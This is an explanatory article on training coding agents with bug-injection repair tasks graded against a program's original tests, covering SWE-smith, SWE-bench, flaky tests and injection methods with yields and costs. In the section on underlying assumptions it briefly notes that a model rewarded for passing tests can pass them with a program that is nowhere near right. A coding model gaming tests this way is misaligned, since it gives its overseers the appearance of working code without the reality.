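# Training tasks made by breaking working code and graded against the original program

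## What a bug-injection task is

A bug-injection task is a repair exercise for an AI system that writes code. Someone deliberately puts a fault into a working program and gives the system the broken version. The system earns a reward if the program's own tests pass again when it has finished. Nobody needs to write a solution, because the original program and its tests already define correct behavior. Researchers have trained repair models on deliberately damaged code since the 2010s, and since 2025 they have done so with whole software projects and tens of thousands of tasks at a time.

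The method has two possible weaknesses. A repair can pass the tests without restoring the program's original behavior, and a bug injected on purpose may teach a model less than one a programmer made by accident.

A *repository* is the folder that holds a software project's source code, tests and usually the record of every past change. A *unit test* is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program on a fixed input and fails if the result differs from the expected one. A *patch* is a file that lists the lines to remove and add to turn one version of the code into another. In a bug-injection task, both the bug and its repair are patches.

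A *coding agent* is a language model that works on a repository in a loop, reading files, changing them and running commands until it stops. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), the largest early collection of bug-injection tasks for such agents, used one called SWE-agent. In each turn, up to a limit of 75, the model writes a short thought and one action, which either edits a file or runs a command.

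A *test-based reward* is a score that a script computes from a test run. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more likely. Yang and colleagues used test results to filter runs, keeping those that ended in a successful repair and training a smaller model to imitate them.

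### The definition, with an example

Write P for the original program, meaning the repository before anyone breaks it, and b for the injected bug. Applying b to P gives the broken program, P + b. A run of the tests on P shows which of them pass; call that set T. Tests that already fail on P say nothing useful about a repair, so the definition leaves them out. A second run, on P + b, divides T into two groups:

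- F, the *fail-to-pass* tests, which pass on P and fail on P + b.
- K, the *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass on both.

The names describe what the solver, the model doing the repair, must achieve. A fail-to-pass test fails when the solver starts and must pass when it finishes. If F is empty, b has broken nothing the tests can detect, so there is no task. b is only a candidate bug until someone has run the tests. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system for producing these tasks in bulk, applies the same condition from the injector's side, accepting a patch only if some test goes from pass to fail.

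The solver submits a repair r, and the rule for paying it is short:

reward(r) = 1 if every test in F and every test in K passes on P + b + r, and 0 otherwise.

The tests in F check that the fault is gone, and those in K check that the repair has not broken something else. Since F and K together make up T, the repaired program must pass every test that the original program passed. Undoing b earns the reward, provided the tests give the same result each time. So does any other change with the same effect on the tests, because the rule does not compare the two programs' code.

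A small function will serve as the example from here on. It works out how many pages a list of n items needs when each page holds `size` items:

```python
def pages(n, size):
    return (n + size - 1) // size
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, and adding `size - 1` before dividing makes the result round up. The repository has two tests, `pages(10, 5) = 2` and `pages(11, 5) = 3`. The injected bug removes the addition, so the function returns `n // size`.

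| Test | Original program | Broken program | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| pages(10, 5) = 2 | returns 2, passes | returns 2, passes | pass-to-pass |
| pages(11, 5) = 3 | returns 3, passes | returns 2, fails | fail-to-pass |

The bug appears only when the last page is partly full, so the test with ten items cannot detect it. A solver would receive the same reward for restoring the original line or for writing `-(-n // size)`, which also rounds up.

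### Tasks mined from real bug reports

The better-known kind of repair task comes from the history of real projects, and the standard collection is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and also changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's change and discarded any request where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

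A model attempting one of these tasks receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader adds the developer's tests, which the model has not seen, applies the model's patch, and requires every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test to pass. The grading rule is the same for an injected bug, but the code and tests come from different places. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) represents a mined task as an issue I, a repository R in its state before the fix, a developer's patch X\*, and reference tests T\*. The broken code R is the older version, and the correct code, R with X\* applied, comes later. With injection, the correct code and its tests already exist, and the bug is added afterward.

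Because of this reversal, the fail-to-pass tests in an injected task are whichever existing tests the bug breaks, whereas in a mined task, someone who had just understood the bug usually wrote tests for it. The tests in an injected task may check the broken behaviour closely or only incidentally. They may also be visible to the solver, as in the work of Yang and colleagues, who add no hidden tests, so their solver can run every fail-to-pass test while it works.

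Tasks mined from real bug reports can also be flawed. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) lists issues that omit information needed to solve them, misleading tests, and fragile environments. To address such problems, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted.

### What injection gains and what it gives up

The most obvious advantage of injecting bugs is that it yields more tasks. A project has a limited number of bugs that someone reported, fixed and tested, but almost any tested function can be broken in several ways. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests, of which about 2.5% became tasks. Yang and colleagues found that 50.1% of their candidate bugs broke at least one test, and they ended with 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, with as many as 2,277 from a single repository, the data-analysis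 library pandas. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since a pull request is a by-product of somebody's work and a candidate bug costs a few cents at most.

Injection also lets many tasks share one environment, meaning an installed copy of the project and the software it depends on. Mined tasks come from different dates in a project's history, and each period may need its own installation, while injected bugs can all start from the same version. The environments for the whole SWE-smith collection take up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that as many tasks built the SWE-bench way would need 50 to 150 terabytes. They put the human labour for SWE-smith at about 20 hours.

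The cost advantage of injected tasks over mined ones is less clear than it was. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an automatic mining pipeline that used an inexpensive model, GPT-4.1-mini, to turn 269 of 671 issues into valid tasks at an average of 4.5 cents each. Yang and colleagues estimate that an injected task costs about 5.3 cents. Automation has made mining cheap, but it cannot increase the number of fixed bugs available to mine.

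Another advantage of injecting a bug is that a repair certainly exists, because undoing the bug is one. Mined tasks also have a known repair, the developer's patch, but their makers must check that the patch installs and runs, and discard the task if it doesn't. Bug injection starts from a version that already works. Whether the solver can work out the intended behaviour still depends on the information in the bug report and the remaining code.

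A SWE-bench task starts from a person's complaint, 195 words long on average, and a developer's decision about what the program ought to do. An injected task has neither, so someone, usually a model, has to write the report afterwards, and "correct" means only "what the program did before". The method also cannot produce requests for anything new. Deleting a feature and asking for it back resembles a feature request, but only for features that the original already had.

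### The assumption underneath

The reward makes sense only if the original program is correct and the tests fail when another program is wrong. Training also requires that practice on the bug help with other bugs. Any of these three conditions can fail while the others hold.

Grading against the original program assumes that the original is correct, but its behavior may be only one reasonable choice, or it may contain bugs. For example, the original function returns 0 for pages(0, 5), but a website that always shows at least one page, even an empty one, would need 1. If a test in the repository required 0, a solver that sensibly returned 1 would lose the reward. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) ran a trained bug detector over popular open-source Python packages and found 19 previously unreported bugs. A task built on code with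 such bugs would treat them as correct behavior.

**The tests cover the program's behaviour well.** Two tests check only two inputs. Without the test pages(11, 5) = 3, the bug `n // size` would break no tests, so the candidate would be discarded even though the function is wrong. Yang and colleagues give missing test coverage as one reason so many of their candidates failed to become tasks. Tests with poor coverage also cause errors in grading, because a repair that is right on the tested inputs but wrong elsewhere still earns the reward.

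*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, looked for a finite set of inputs D such that any program P that is correct on D is correct everywhere. No such set exists for arbitrary programs, because one can always write a program that is right on D and wrong outside it. The paper therefore required that P not be "pathological", meaning that a competent programmer who understood the task had written it, so that if it was wrong it was at least close to right. Ordinary test suites rely on something like this condition. Programs written by a model in training probably don't meet it, because the model is rewarded for passing the tests and can do so with a program that is nowhere near right.

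**The bug resembles bugs that matter.** The early evidence is mixed. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that an agent told to introduce bugs produced ones with little variety, typically far simpler than real bugs. Asking the agent to add features, and keeping the cases where it accidentally broke something, produced harder bugs. Injected bugs also tend to be smaller than real ones. The median SWE-smith bug touches 5 lines, whereas the developers' fixes in SWE-bench average 32.8, though a few very large fixes raise that average, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Small or easy bugs may still be useful for training, but finding out requires training experiments.

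### From mutation testing to SWE-smith

Breaking programs on purpose began as a way to examine tests. In mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out in 1978, a tester makes many copies of a program, puts a small change into each, and counts how many of the changed copies, called mutants, cause a test to fail. A mutant that no test catches points to a gap in the test suite. The method assumes that competent programmers make small mistakes, and that tests which catch simple errors will also catch most complicated ones. A bug-injection task also starts by breaking a working program, but it relies on the tests to measure whoever repairs the program.

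Bug injection became a training method with *self-supervised* repair, in which working code is damaged and the undamaged version serves as the answer. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) objected that earlier work had damaged code at random, which produces errors that people seldom make. Human programmers, for example, left out parentheses about ten times as often in nested expressions as elsewhere. Yasunaga and Liang instead trained a "breaker" on real errors that a "fixer" had repaired, trained the fixer on the breaker's output, and repeated both steps. On broken Python snippets, the fixer's success rate rose from 62.0% to 90.5%. But they checked the repairs only with a parser, which tests whether code is well formed. They wanted repairs to preserve the code's meaning but had no automatic way to check this, so they limited how much the fixer could change.

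Allamanis and colleagues worked on semantic bugs in the same year. They trained a detector to find and undo inserted bugs, and a second model to choose bugs that the detector found hard. Each bug was one of four small changes: a wrong variable, swapped arguments, a wrong operator or a wrong constant. The detector was trained to predict the exact edit that reversed the insertion, without using any tests. On 2,374 real bugs, it improved on baseline methods by up to 30%, but its false-positive rate was about 98%, which the researchers called impractical.

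Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2022) introduced test runs in *SelfAPR*. They altered working versions of 17 Java projects by rule, compiled each altered program and ran the project's tests on it. This gave 1,039,873 training samples, of which 408,858 failed at least one test and the rest did not compile. They trained a model to produce the original code from the broken code and the error message. The model correctly repaired 110 of 818 real bugs. On one part of that benchmark, samples taken from the project under repair accounted for 20 extra repairs. This is fairly direct evidence that training on injected bugs can help a model repair real ones, at least within the same project.

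SWE-smith extended the idea to agents and whole repositories in 2025. It creates bugs with language models, mechanical edits, reverted pull requests and combinations of these. A repair counts if it passes the tests, whereas SelfAPR trained its model to reproduce the original text. Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 5,016 successful runs by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 33.4 percentage points. It is hard to say how much the bugs themselves contributed to that gain, because the model was also learning to imitate a stronger one.

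Later work has also started to train the model that writes the bugs. Wei and colleagues use a single model both to inject bugs and to fix them. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses 13,407 real fixes from 688 repositories, so that each turns working code into buggy code, and trains a model on the reversed fixes to insert similar bugs into code it has not seen.

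## Choosing the repository and recording how it behaves unbroken

Before anyone can usefully break a program, they have to get it running and find out which of its tests pass. They install the repository in a container, find the command that runs the tests, write a parser that turns the output into a list of results, and run the tests on the untouched code. A *container* is an isolated set of files and software that a script can start, use and throw away, and an *image* is the saved template from which containers start. The run on the untouched code, called the *baseline run*, determines T, the set of passing tests on which every later reward depends.

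### Installing the program

Yang and colleagues had an agent install each repository, starting from the latest version on a bare Ubuntu system. The agent had at most 100 steps to install the package and get the tests running. On average it took 17 steps and cost 72 cents, because most Python projects include a contributor's guide with the right commands. A person then read the log, copied out the commands that worked, checked that more than 80% of the tests passed, and saved an image. Reading the log took about seven minutes per repository. Writing the parser for the test output took another minute, since projects with the same test runner can share one. One researcher did this for 125 repositories in about 18 hours and gave up on 17 others.

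The image holds one *commit*, a saved version of the project, and each injected bug is a small patch on top of it. This saves storage because many tasks share one image. The images are about 2.3 gigabytes each, close to the 2.6-gigabyte average in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 mined tasks. SWE-Gym, however, needs a separate image for every task. But a fault in a shared image affects every task built on it.

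*SWE-Hub* replaces the human check with a stricter division of work between agents. A missing library and a wrong answer can both show up as a failing test, so an agent that works until "the tests pass" may not know when to stop. One agent installs software only until the test runner starts and produces readable results, even if those results are failures. A second agent finds the test command, a search that Wei and colleagues leave to the model they are training, and converts its output to a standard format. Before accepting the image, the system starts a fresh container from it and runs everything again. The agents have a clear stopping point, but a repository where half the tests fail could still get through, so a minimum pass rate like Yang's remains useful.

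A parser that misses a test makes it look as if the code had broken. For *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built environments for mined tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages. They found that in Scala and related languages the names and order of tests in the printed output can change from run to run, so they use a structured XML report from the test runner where it can produce one. Elsewhere a model writes the parser from the log of a successful run, with up to five more attempts if the parser fails on other logs. For compiled languages such as C++, their scripts also rebuild the program after every patch. Otherwise the tests would run the old compiled version and an injected bug would appear to have no effect.

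### Which repositories are worth the trouble

Yang and colleagues started with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages as of November 2024 and dropped those with fewer than 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on GitHub. They also checked the licences and removed the 12 repositories in SWE-bench, so that the trained model would not be tested on repositories it had trained on.

Less selective starting lists lose far more repositories. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with more than 1,000 GitHub repositories and kept 77. They required only that a repository build inside a container and have tests that run, and they used an agent to repair broken installations.

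Han and colleagues then ran each test suite, recorded which functions each test was connected to, and allowed the injector to change only those functions. In a comparison on 25 repositories, the share of candidates that passed filtering rose from 35.0% (20,638 of 59,002) to 50.7% (24,995 of 49,318). The restriction may not explain the whole increase, because the restricted injector was also given the relevant tests and could target what they check.

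The second product line in SWE-Hub combines similar records from the baseline run with a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which others, to find code that the tests exercise and that other parts of the program depend on. A bug there can cause a failure several files away, which makes it harder to trace. Both methods limit training to code that the tests run.

### Flaky tests

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Typical causes are timing, random numbers, test order, and calls to outside websites. Even a low rate of flakiness makes the reward much less reliable, because the reward depends on all the tests together.

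Suppose a suite contains ten tests that each fail 1% of the time, independently, for reasons unconnected with the code. At least one will fail in 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of runs. If the pipeline tests only once a harmless candidate bug, such as a renamed local variable, there is a 9.6% chance that the change will look like a real bug and the solver will receive a task with nothing to repair. Similarly, a correct repair tested once during grading has a 9.6% chance of losing its reward, which is a *false fail*.

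Repeating the tests nearly eliminates the first error. If a candidate counts as a bug only when the same test fails in all three runs, a flaky test that fails 1% of the time has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of causing a mistake. Ten such tests together have about a one-in-100,000 chance (0.001%).

The same rule makes the second error worse. A repair has to pass every test, so requiring three clean runs gives each flaky test three chances to fail, and the share of correct repairs rejected rises to 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. The better remedy is to find the flaky tests in advance and remove them from T. Rerunning a failed test and accepting a pass on any of three tries brings the error down to 0.001% again, but it rewards bad repairs more often. A repair that makes a test pass only half the time would earn the reward in 87.5% of gradings instead of 50%.

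Finding flaky tests takes more runs than most pipelines use. Three baseline runs have only a 3% chance of catching a test that fails 1% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) reports that 170 runs are needed for 95% confidence that a test is not flaky, leaving aside flakiness caused by test order. According to *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), the researchers who built one earlier dataset ran each project's suite 10,000 times.

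Tasks that share an environment can also share its baseline runs. Yang and colleagues discard any candidate that pushes the test run past two minutes, so 170 baseline runs of a suite within that limit would take less than six hours of machine time, or under a minute per task at their average of 381 tasks per repository. Mined tasks with separate environments would each need their own 170 runs.

The order of the tests also has to vary between runs. Some tests pass only if another test has run first, and the Python study estimates that 31 runs in random order would reveal such tests with 95% confidence. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) ran each test alone, and noted that repeating a test this way, however many times, cannot reveal flakiness that depends on other tests.

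Tests that give stable results on the original code can still be flaky after a bug is injected. For example, the injected change might remove a sorting step, making the answer depend on chance ordering. If the fail-to-pass test then passes one time in ten, a solver that does nothing will get the reward one time in ten. Han and colleagues remove such tasks. The three-failure rule catches some of them, but it would miss this one 73% of the time.

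### How unstable the published environments are

The most direct measurement comes from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which ran the known correct solution to each task three times, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept only the tasks whose results all matched. This removed 166 of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks (6.8%) and 9.4% of candidates from SWE-rebench, another mined collection. Most of the SWE-Gym failures came from tests that relied on the order of items in a set, Python's randomized hashing, or the machine's time zone. Since three runs miss rare failures, the true share of flaky tasks is probably higher.

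These researchers also stored fixed copies of the software packages that tasks install, and recorded the web traffic of tests that contact outside sites for replay. Some test results still varied with the order in which the file system listed files.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, 2026) found much less randomness in SWE-bench Verified, a better-vetted collection. They reran 1,929 old gradings of agents' patches three times each, and only two gave inconsistent verdicts, both on the same task. Limiting each container to a quarter of a processor changed the majority verdict on those two gradings and no others. The two studies are hard to compare because Ding and colleagues did not try to provoke flakiness, and many of the patches they reran were wrong and would fail whether or not the flaky tests passed.

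Changes in the environment affected more verdicts than chance did. In 23 cases the new verdict differed from the archived one in all six reruns. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the researchers' sealed containers could not reach, and seven followed a correction to the official list of required tests. The other seven differences had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the images changed 16 majority verdicts, eight times as many as had varied between identical runs. This is a good reason to keep the image as well as its build instructions.

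Ding and colleagues also checked 120 tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a collection of longer mined tasks. The reference solution failed every run on two tasks, and the tests exceeded the 8-gigabyte memory limit on four more. Another solution failed only with the network off, because its tests download packages. Running offline can also cause valid patches to fail. In a sample of tasks chosen because the reference solution changed a dependency, 6 of 15 previously accepted patches failed with a store of packages built from that solution, because they needed other versions. This is less of a problem for bug-injection tasks, since undoing the bug requires no new package, but a correct solution that adds one could still go unrewarded.

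Retrying the reference solution until it passes is a poor screen. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed run of the reference solution up to ten times. A solution that passes only 30% of the time would get through this screen about 98% of the time. If the grader then ran the tests once, it would reject 70% of repairs as good as the reference solution.

### When the original program is wrong

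A stable baseline run records what the program does, which may not be what it should do.

Some tests fail on the original program every time, and the 80% rule admits repositories where almost a fifth of the tests do. The error messages from these failures usually show whether the installation is missing something, which an agent can fix, or whether the program or the test is wrong. The reward ignores these tests, but a solver that sees them fail may spend steps on a fault that nobody injected. Removing them from the solver's copy avoids this. They are still worth keeping for screening, because a candidate bug that makes one of them pass has probably corrected something, and the pipeline should discard it even if it breaks other tests.

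Defects that the tests don't detect do little harm at first, because a solver can keep or correct them and earn the same reward. They become harmful if somebody later writes extra tests by copying the original program's outputs, because solvers must then reproduce the defects to pass. Skipping functions named in the project's open bug reports would avoid some of these cases, but not defects that nobody has reported, like those that Allamanis and colleagues found.

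Tests that record a defect as the expected result are the most troublesome because they pass in the baseline run and so appear sound. A developer can create one by running a function and pasting its output into the test. When many bugs are injected into one commit, such a test is likely to affect the reward on at least one task. For example, Yang and colleagues injected 267 bugs into Flask, a web framework, and together the bugs broke 422 of its 474 tests. Some of their bugs came from asking a model to rewrite a function from its description, without asking for a mistake. If the new version is right where the original was wrong, the test fails, and the pipeline even treats the correct code as the bug and the original defect as the fix.

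People can catch some of this by reading the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* had reviewers check every fail-to-pass test against the task description and drop those that were irrelevant or too broad. For injected bugs, one review of the suite would serve every task in the repository. Comparing the tests with those in a later release takes less work, but it finds only the mistakes the maintainers have noticed. If they changed an expected value in a bug fix, the old value was probably wrong.

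### A checklist for accepting a repository

The numbers below come from the work described above, except where they follow from the arithmetic.

1. Check that the licence permits the use and that the repository is not in the benchmark that will evaluate the trained model.
2. Build the image three times, as in *SWE-Bench++* (2025), and reject the repository if any build fails to start.
3. Run the tests in a fresh container with the network off. Replay recorded traffic for tests that need it, or drop them.
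4. Confirm that the parser returns the same test names every time.
5. Require more than 80% of the tests to pass, and read the errors from the rest. Reject the repository if a missing library explains them and nobody can install it.
6. Reject a suite that takes longer than two minutes, or raise the limit and budget for the extra machine time.
7. Run the whole suite about 170 times, at least 31 of them in random order, and remove every test whose result changes.
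8. List the functions that the remaining tests reach. If few are left, the repository will yield few tasks.
9. Drop tests that contradict the documentation or a later bug fix.
10. Save the image and the final list of passing tests together, and repeat the baseline run after any change to the image, the machine or the memory limit.

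## Breaking the code

Once a repository has an image and a list T of passing tests, the injector has to change the code so that at least one test in T fails. Yang and colleagues did this in five ways. They edited functions by fixed rules; asked a model to introduce a bug, to rewrite a function from scratch, or to undo an old pull request; and combined bugs that had each already broken a test.

The function pages() is too small to show all of these, so suppose the same repository also has a function that returns the items on one page:

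```python
def page_items(items, page, size):
    if page < 1 or page > pages(len(items), size):
        return []
    start = (page - 1) * size
    return items[start:start + size]
```

It calls pages() to reject page numbers that are too high. A test in a separate file uses eleven items, the letters a to k, with five to a page, and checks that page 3 holds only k.

### Editing by rule

A parser turns source code into a *syntax tree*, whose nodes are the statements, operations and values in the code. In the tree for `(n + size - 1) // size`, the division is at the top, with the sum on one side below it and `size` on the other. A rule-based edit changes or removes a node, and a program converts the tree back into source code. No model takes part, so a candidate costs almost nothing. Four of Yang's 13 rules would change the last line of pages() like this:

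```python
return (n - size - 1) // size   # change an operator: both tests fail
return (n + size - 2) // size   # change a constant by one: the 11-item test fails
return (n + size) // size       # drop part of an expression: the 10-item test fails
return (size + n - 1) // size   # swap operands: nothing fails
```

The last version gives the same answer as the original on every input, so it is an *equivalent mutant* and can't be used as a bug.

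Yang's program would probably not change pages(), because most of its rules apply only to functions above a minimum complexity. Yang and colleagues measure complexity by counting conditionals, loops, Boolean operators, exception handlers and comparisons, so pages() scores 0 and page_items() scores 4. The minimum excludes functions that do little more than return a stored value. The program also changes each place that matches a rule only with a set probability, so a function with ten conditionals may keep some of them.

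The rules differ a good deal in how often they break a test:

| Edit | Candidates | Broke a test |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the if and else blocks | 4,695 | 49.4% |
| Remove assignments | 5,470 | 48.6% |
| Remove methods from a class | 2,506 | 47.1% |
| Shuffle the lines of a function | 9,055 | 44.3% |
| Remove loops | 1,945 | 44.2% |
| Remove conditionals | 5,288 | 43.7% |
| Remove try or with blocks | 884 | 41.6% |
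| Change a constant by one | 723 | 35.5% |
| Remove the parent class | 1,401 | 33.0% |
| Drop part of an expression | 747 | 30.1% |
| Change an operator | 1,507 | 29.9% |
| Swap operands | 2,141 | 22.6% |
| Reorder the methods of a class | 2,504 | 1.9% |

Python finds a method by its name, so reordering the methods in a class rarely breaks anything. Swapping operands is harmless in an addition or a test for equality. The edits near the top of the table remove or scramble whole statements. Their yield is high, but some of the bugs they create are easy to find. A function that has lost an assignment, for example, will often crash on a missing variable, and the error message gives the variable's name and the line.

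### Asking a model for a bug

Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini one function or class at a time and asked for a new version with a logical bug that would break existing tests. They wrote a list of nine kinds of bug, among them off-by-one errors, wrong default values and silently ignored exceptions, and showed the model three of them at random on each call. They told it to avoid syntax errors and changes to the function's parameters, which are easy to find. They also had to forbid comments about the bug, because the model otherwise tended to point it out in a comment. A typical result for page_items() would be a change of one character in the condition:

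```python
    if page < 1 or page >= pages(len(items), size):
```

The last page now always comes back empty, and the test that expects k fails.

Yang's injector had one attempt per function and worked without the tests. *Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 930 repair tasks from 30 Python repositories, gives its injector more help. The injector, o4-mini, sees some of the relevant tests, submits up to five versions of the function and gets the test results after each. It is prompted to avoid inserting an unusual string that the solver could find with a text search, and to keep checking whether it would easily fix the resulting error and try again if so. This takes several model calls per bug, while Yang's method takes one.

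### Asking a model to write the function again

A model can also produce a bug without being asked for one. For this method Yang and colleagues deleted a function's body, showed the model the rest of the file, and asked it to implement the function from its header and *docstring*, the description that programmers write at the top of a function. The prompt does not mention bugs. For pages(), a model might write:

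```python
def pages(n, size):
    """Return the number of pages needed for n items."""
    return n // size + 1
```

This returns the right page count for eleven items, but for ten it returns 3 pages instead of 2. It therefore fails the test that the earlier bug, `n // size`, passed.

A model can write a sensible function and still fail a test, because docstrings seldom cover every detail. For example, the original function might raise a particular error for a page size of zero, and a test might check for that error even though the docstring doesn't mention it. The model would then have to rediscover this convention to pass. This method therefore suits projects with careful docstrings.

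### Undoing an old pull request

A project's history contains fixes for real bugs, and reversing a fix brings the bug back. The obvious way to do this is to apply the old patch backward with git, the program that records a project's changes, but for most patches that failed. Yang and colleagues looked at 100 patches from sqlfluff, a tool that checks database queries, and found that most of the changes were still in the code. Other edits to the same files had moved them, so git could no longer match the patch to the file. Suppose somebody had fixed pages() when its parameters had other names:

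```diff
-    return count // per_page
+    return (count + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

The line with the plus sign no longer exists, so git cannot reverse the patch. A person or a language model can still see that undoing the fix today means writing `return n // size`. Yang and colleagues gave a model the old patch and the current file and asked it to rewrite the file without the change. They used pull requests from January 2023 onward, with some exceptions, and skipped any that changed more than 8 files, because no system had then solved a SWE-bench task that required editing more than 6.

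To check whether the method recreates the right bugs, the researchers tried to reproduce 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django, a web framework. They recovered 92. In 84 of these, exactly the same tests failed as in the SWE-bench version. In the other 8, only some of those tests failed, because the project had removed the rest.

Attempts to undo pull requests in general broke a test only 33.8% of the time. The Django tasks had already passed SWE-bench's filter, but here Yang and colleagues took any pull request that changed Python files. Many of these tidy code or add something that no test covers, so undoing them breaks no tests. The looser rule still makes more of a project's history usable. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains an injector on reversed pull requests, much as *SWE-at-Scale* does.

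### Combining bugs

All the edits so far, except some of the undone pull requests, stay inside one function or class. To get larger tasks, Yang and colleagues merged bugs that had each already broken a test. Here are two bugs in the example repository:

```python
def pages(n, size):
    return n // size

def page_items(items, page, size):
    if page < 1 or page > pages(len(items), size):
        return []
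    start = page * size
    return items[start:start + size]
```

The test that expects k now gets an empty list for two reasons. Fixing only pages() leaves the starting position wrong, and fixing only page_items() leaves page 3 out of range, so a solver that makes just one of these fixes sees no change in this test's result.

One version of the method merges two to four bugs from the same file and keeps at most three combinations per file. The other merges two to five bugs from the same folder that together change at least two files. Yang and colleagues chose folders because 75% of the SWE-bench tasks that edit several files stay within one folder. The program uses each bug in at most one combination, so that a few bugs don't appear in dozens of tasks. Merging can fail when two edits overlap, for example when one edited function contains the other.

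### What each method yields and costs

Yang and colleagues tested 100,074 candidates in all:

| Method | Yield | Tasks | Cost per candidate | Median fail-to-pass tests | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0.00¢ | 15 | 11 |
| Model asked for a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 4 | 3 |
| Model asked to rewrite a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 4 | 24 |
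| Undone pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 3 | 14 |
| Rule-based edit | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0.00¢ | 7 | 5 |
| All | 50.1% | 50,137 | 2.32¢ | 6 | 5 |

Combined bugs pass the check so often because each part had already broken a test on its own. Surprisingly, 324 of the 10,416 combinations still failed. Yang and colleagues do not explain these failures, but two bugs can occasionally cancel each other out, and a combination may push the test run past the time limit.

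Requests for a bug fail 44% of the time, either because no test covers the changed behavior or because the change was harmless. The rewriting prompt does not ask for a bug, so its 35.0% is the rate at which ordinary attempts at a function failed the tests. Every requested bug that broke a test was in code the tests reach, so if both methods drew on a similar mix of functions, the tests reach at least 56% of them. This gives a rough upper limit of 35.0/56.0, or about 63%, on how often rewriting a function that the tests reach breaks a test. Yields were below 25% in 10 repositories and above 75% in 27, and Yang and colleagues found that projects with lower test coverage generally had lower yields.

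The table gives the cost per candidate, so a fair comparison has to divide by yield to account for the failures. That gives 0.7 cents for each valid requested bug, 11.2 cents for a rewritten function and 16.4 cents for an undone pull request. Rewriting costs more because the prompt contains a whole file, and undoing a pull request costs more because the model has to write whole files out again. Yang and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 rewritten bugs at $65, including 2.54 cents for each written bug report, but they leave out the rejected candidates. Including those raises the total to about $138.

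The table's average cost of 2.32 cents is hard to reconcile with its other rows, which work out at about 1 cent per candidate. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yang and colleagues give higher medians for lines edited than the table does: 19 for combined bugs, 20 for undone pull requests and 7 for rule-based edits. The order of the methods is much the same with either set of medians.

### Why JavaScript yielded less

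Li and Khatua (2026), in *[SWE-Smith Multilingual] Expanding to JavaScript*, described a JavaScript version of the rule-based method on the SWE-bench project's website in January 2026. They used 14 rules to generate 35,697 candidates from 74 repositories. Of these, 6,099 (17.1%) were valid, compared with 40.2% for the Python rules.

Much of the gap comes from test runs that never worked. Forty of the 74 repositories supplied 16,187 candidates, 45% of the total, but produced no valid bugs. The slide-show library reveal.js supplied 1,965 of them. Li and Khatua say their program could not parse the results of the baseline run in 20 of the 40, and the other 20 had fewer than 50 candidates, too few to be worth testing. But their list shows only 12 repositories with fewer than 50, so parsing or some other fault must have stopped more than 20. They generated bugs before they knew whether the tests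 ran, and they now plan to check first that at least one test passes.

Leaving out the 40 repositories raises the yield to 31.3%, which is probably too high, since some of them may have run properly but had poor tests. Li and Khatua's pass rates for each rule imply an overall pass rate of about 25%. Their rates are higher than valid bugs divided by candidates, apparently because they omit candidates whose tests never ran.

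Even these higher rates are lower than Python's for all nine rules that the two versions share. Swapping if and else blocks broke a test 35.7% of the time in JavaScript and 49.4% in Python, and removing assignments did so 25.4% of the time in JavaScript and 48.6% in Python. The consistent gap suggests that the JavaScript projects have thinner tests, although nobody has measured their coverage. Results for single projects fit this explanation. In mathjs, a mathematics library with thorough unit tests and a lot of arithmetic to alter, 62.8% of candidates became bugs, compared with 45 of 1,590 in audiobookshelf, an audiobook server.

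### Making the failure appear far from the bug

All of these methods choose a function without asking what else depends on it. The Bug Agent in *SWE-Hub* starts from that question, using the call graph to choose its target. It reads the code that calls the target and the tests concerned. It then picks a plausible reason for a change at random, such as speed, simpler code or newer syntax, and rewrites a whole block with that reason in mind, so that the patch looks like ordinary maintenance and quietly breaks something that other code relies on. Finally it runs the tests. If the reason were "simplify", the new pages() might be:

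```python
def pages(n, size):
    return round(n / size)
```

With eleven items, the broken code returns 2, so page_items() loses its last page. A test in another file then fails, even though nobody edited the function it tests. The agent can also make coordinated changes in several modules that resemble a half-finished migration.

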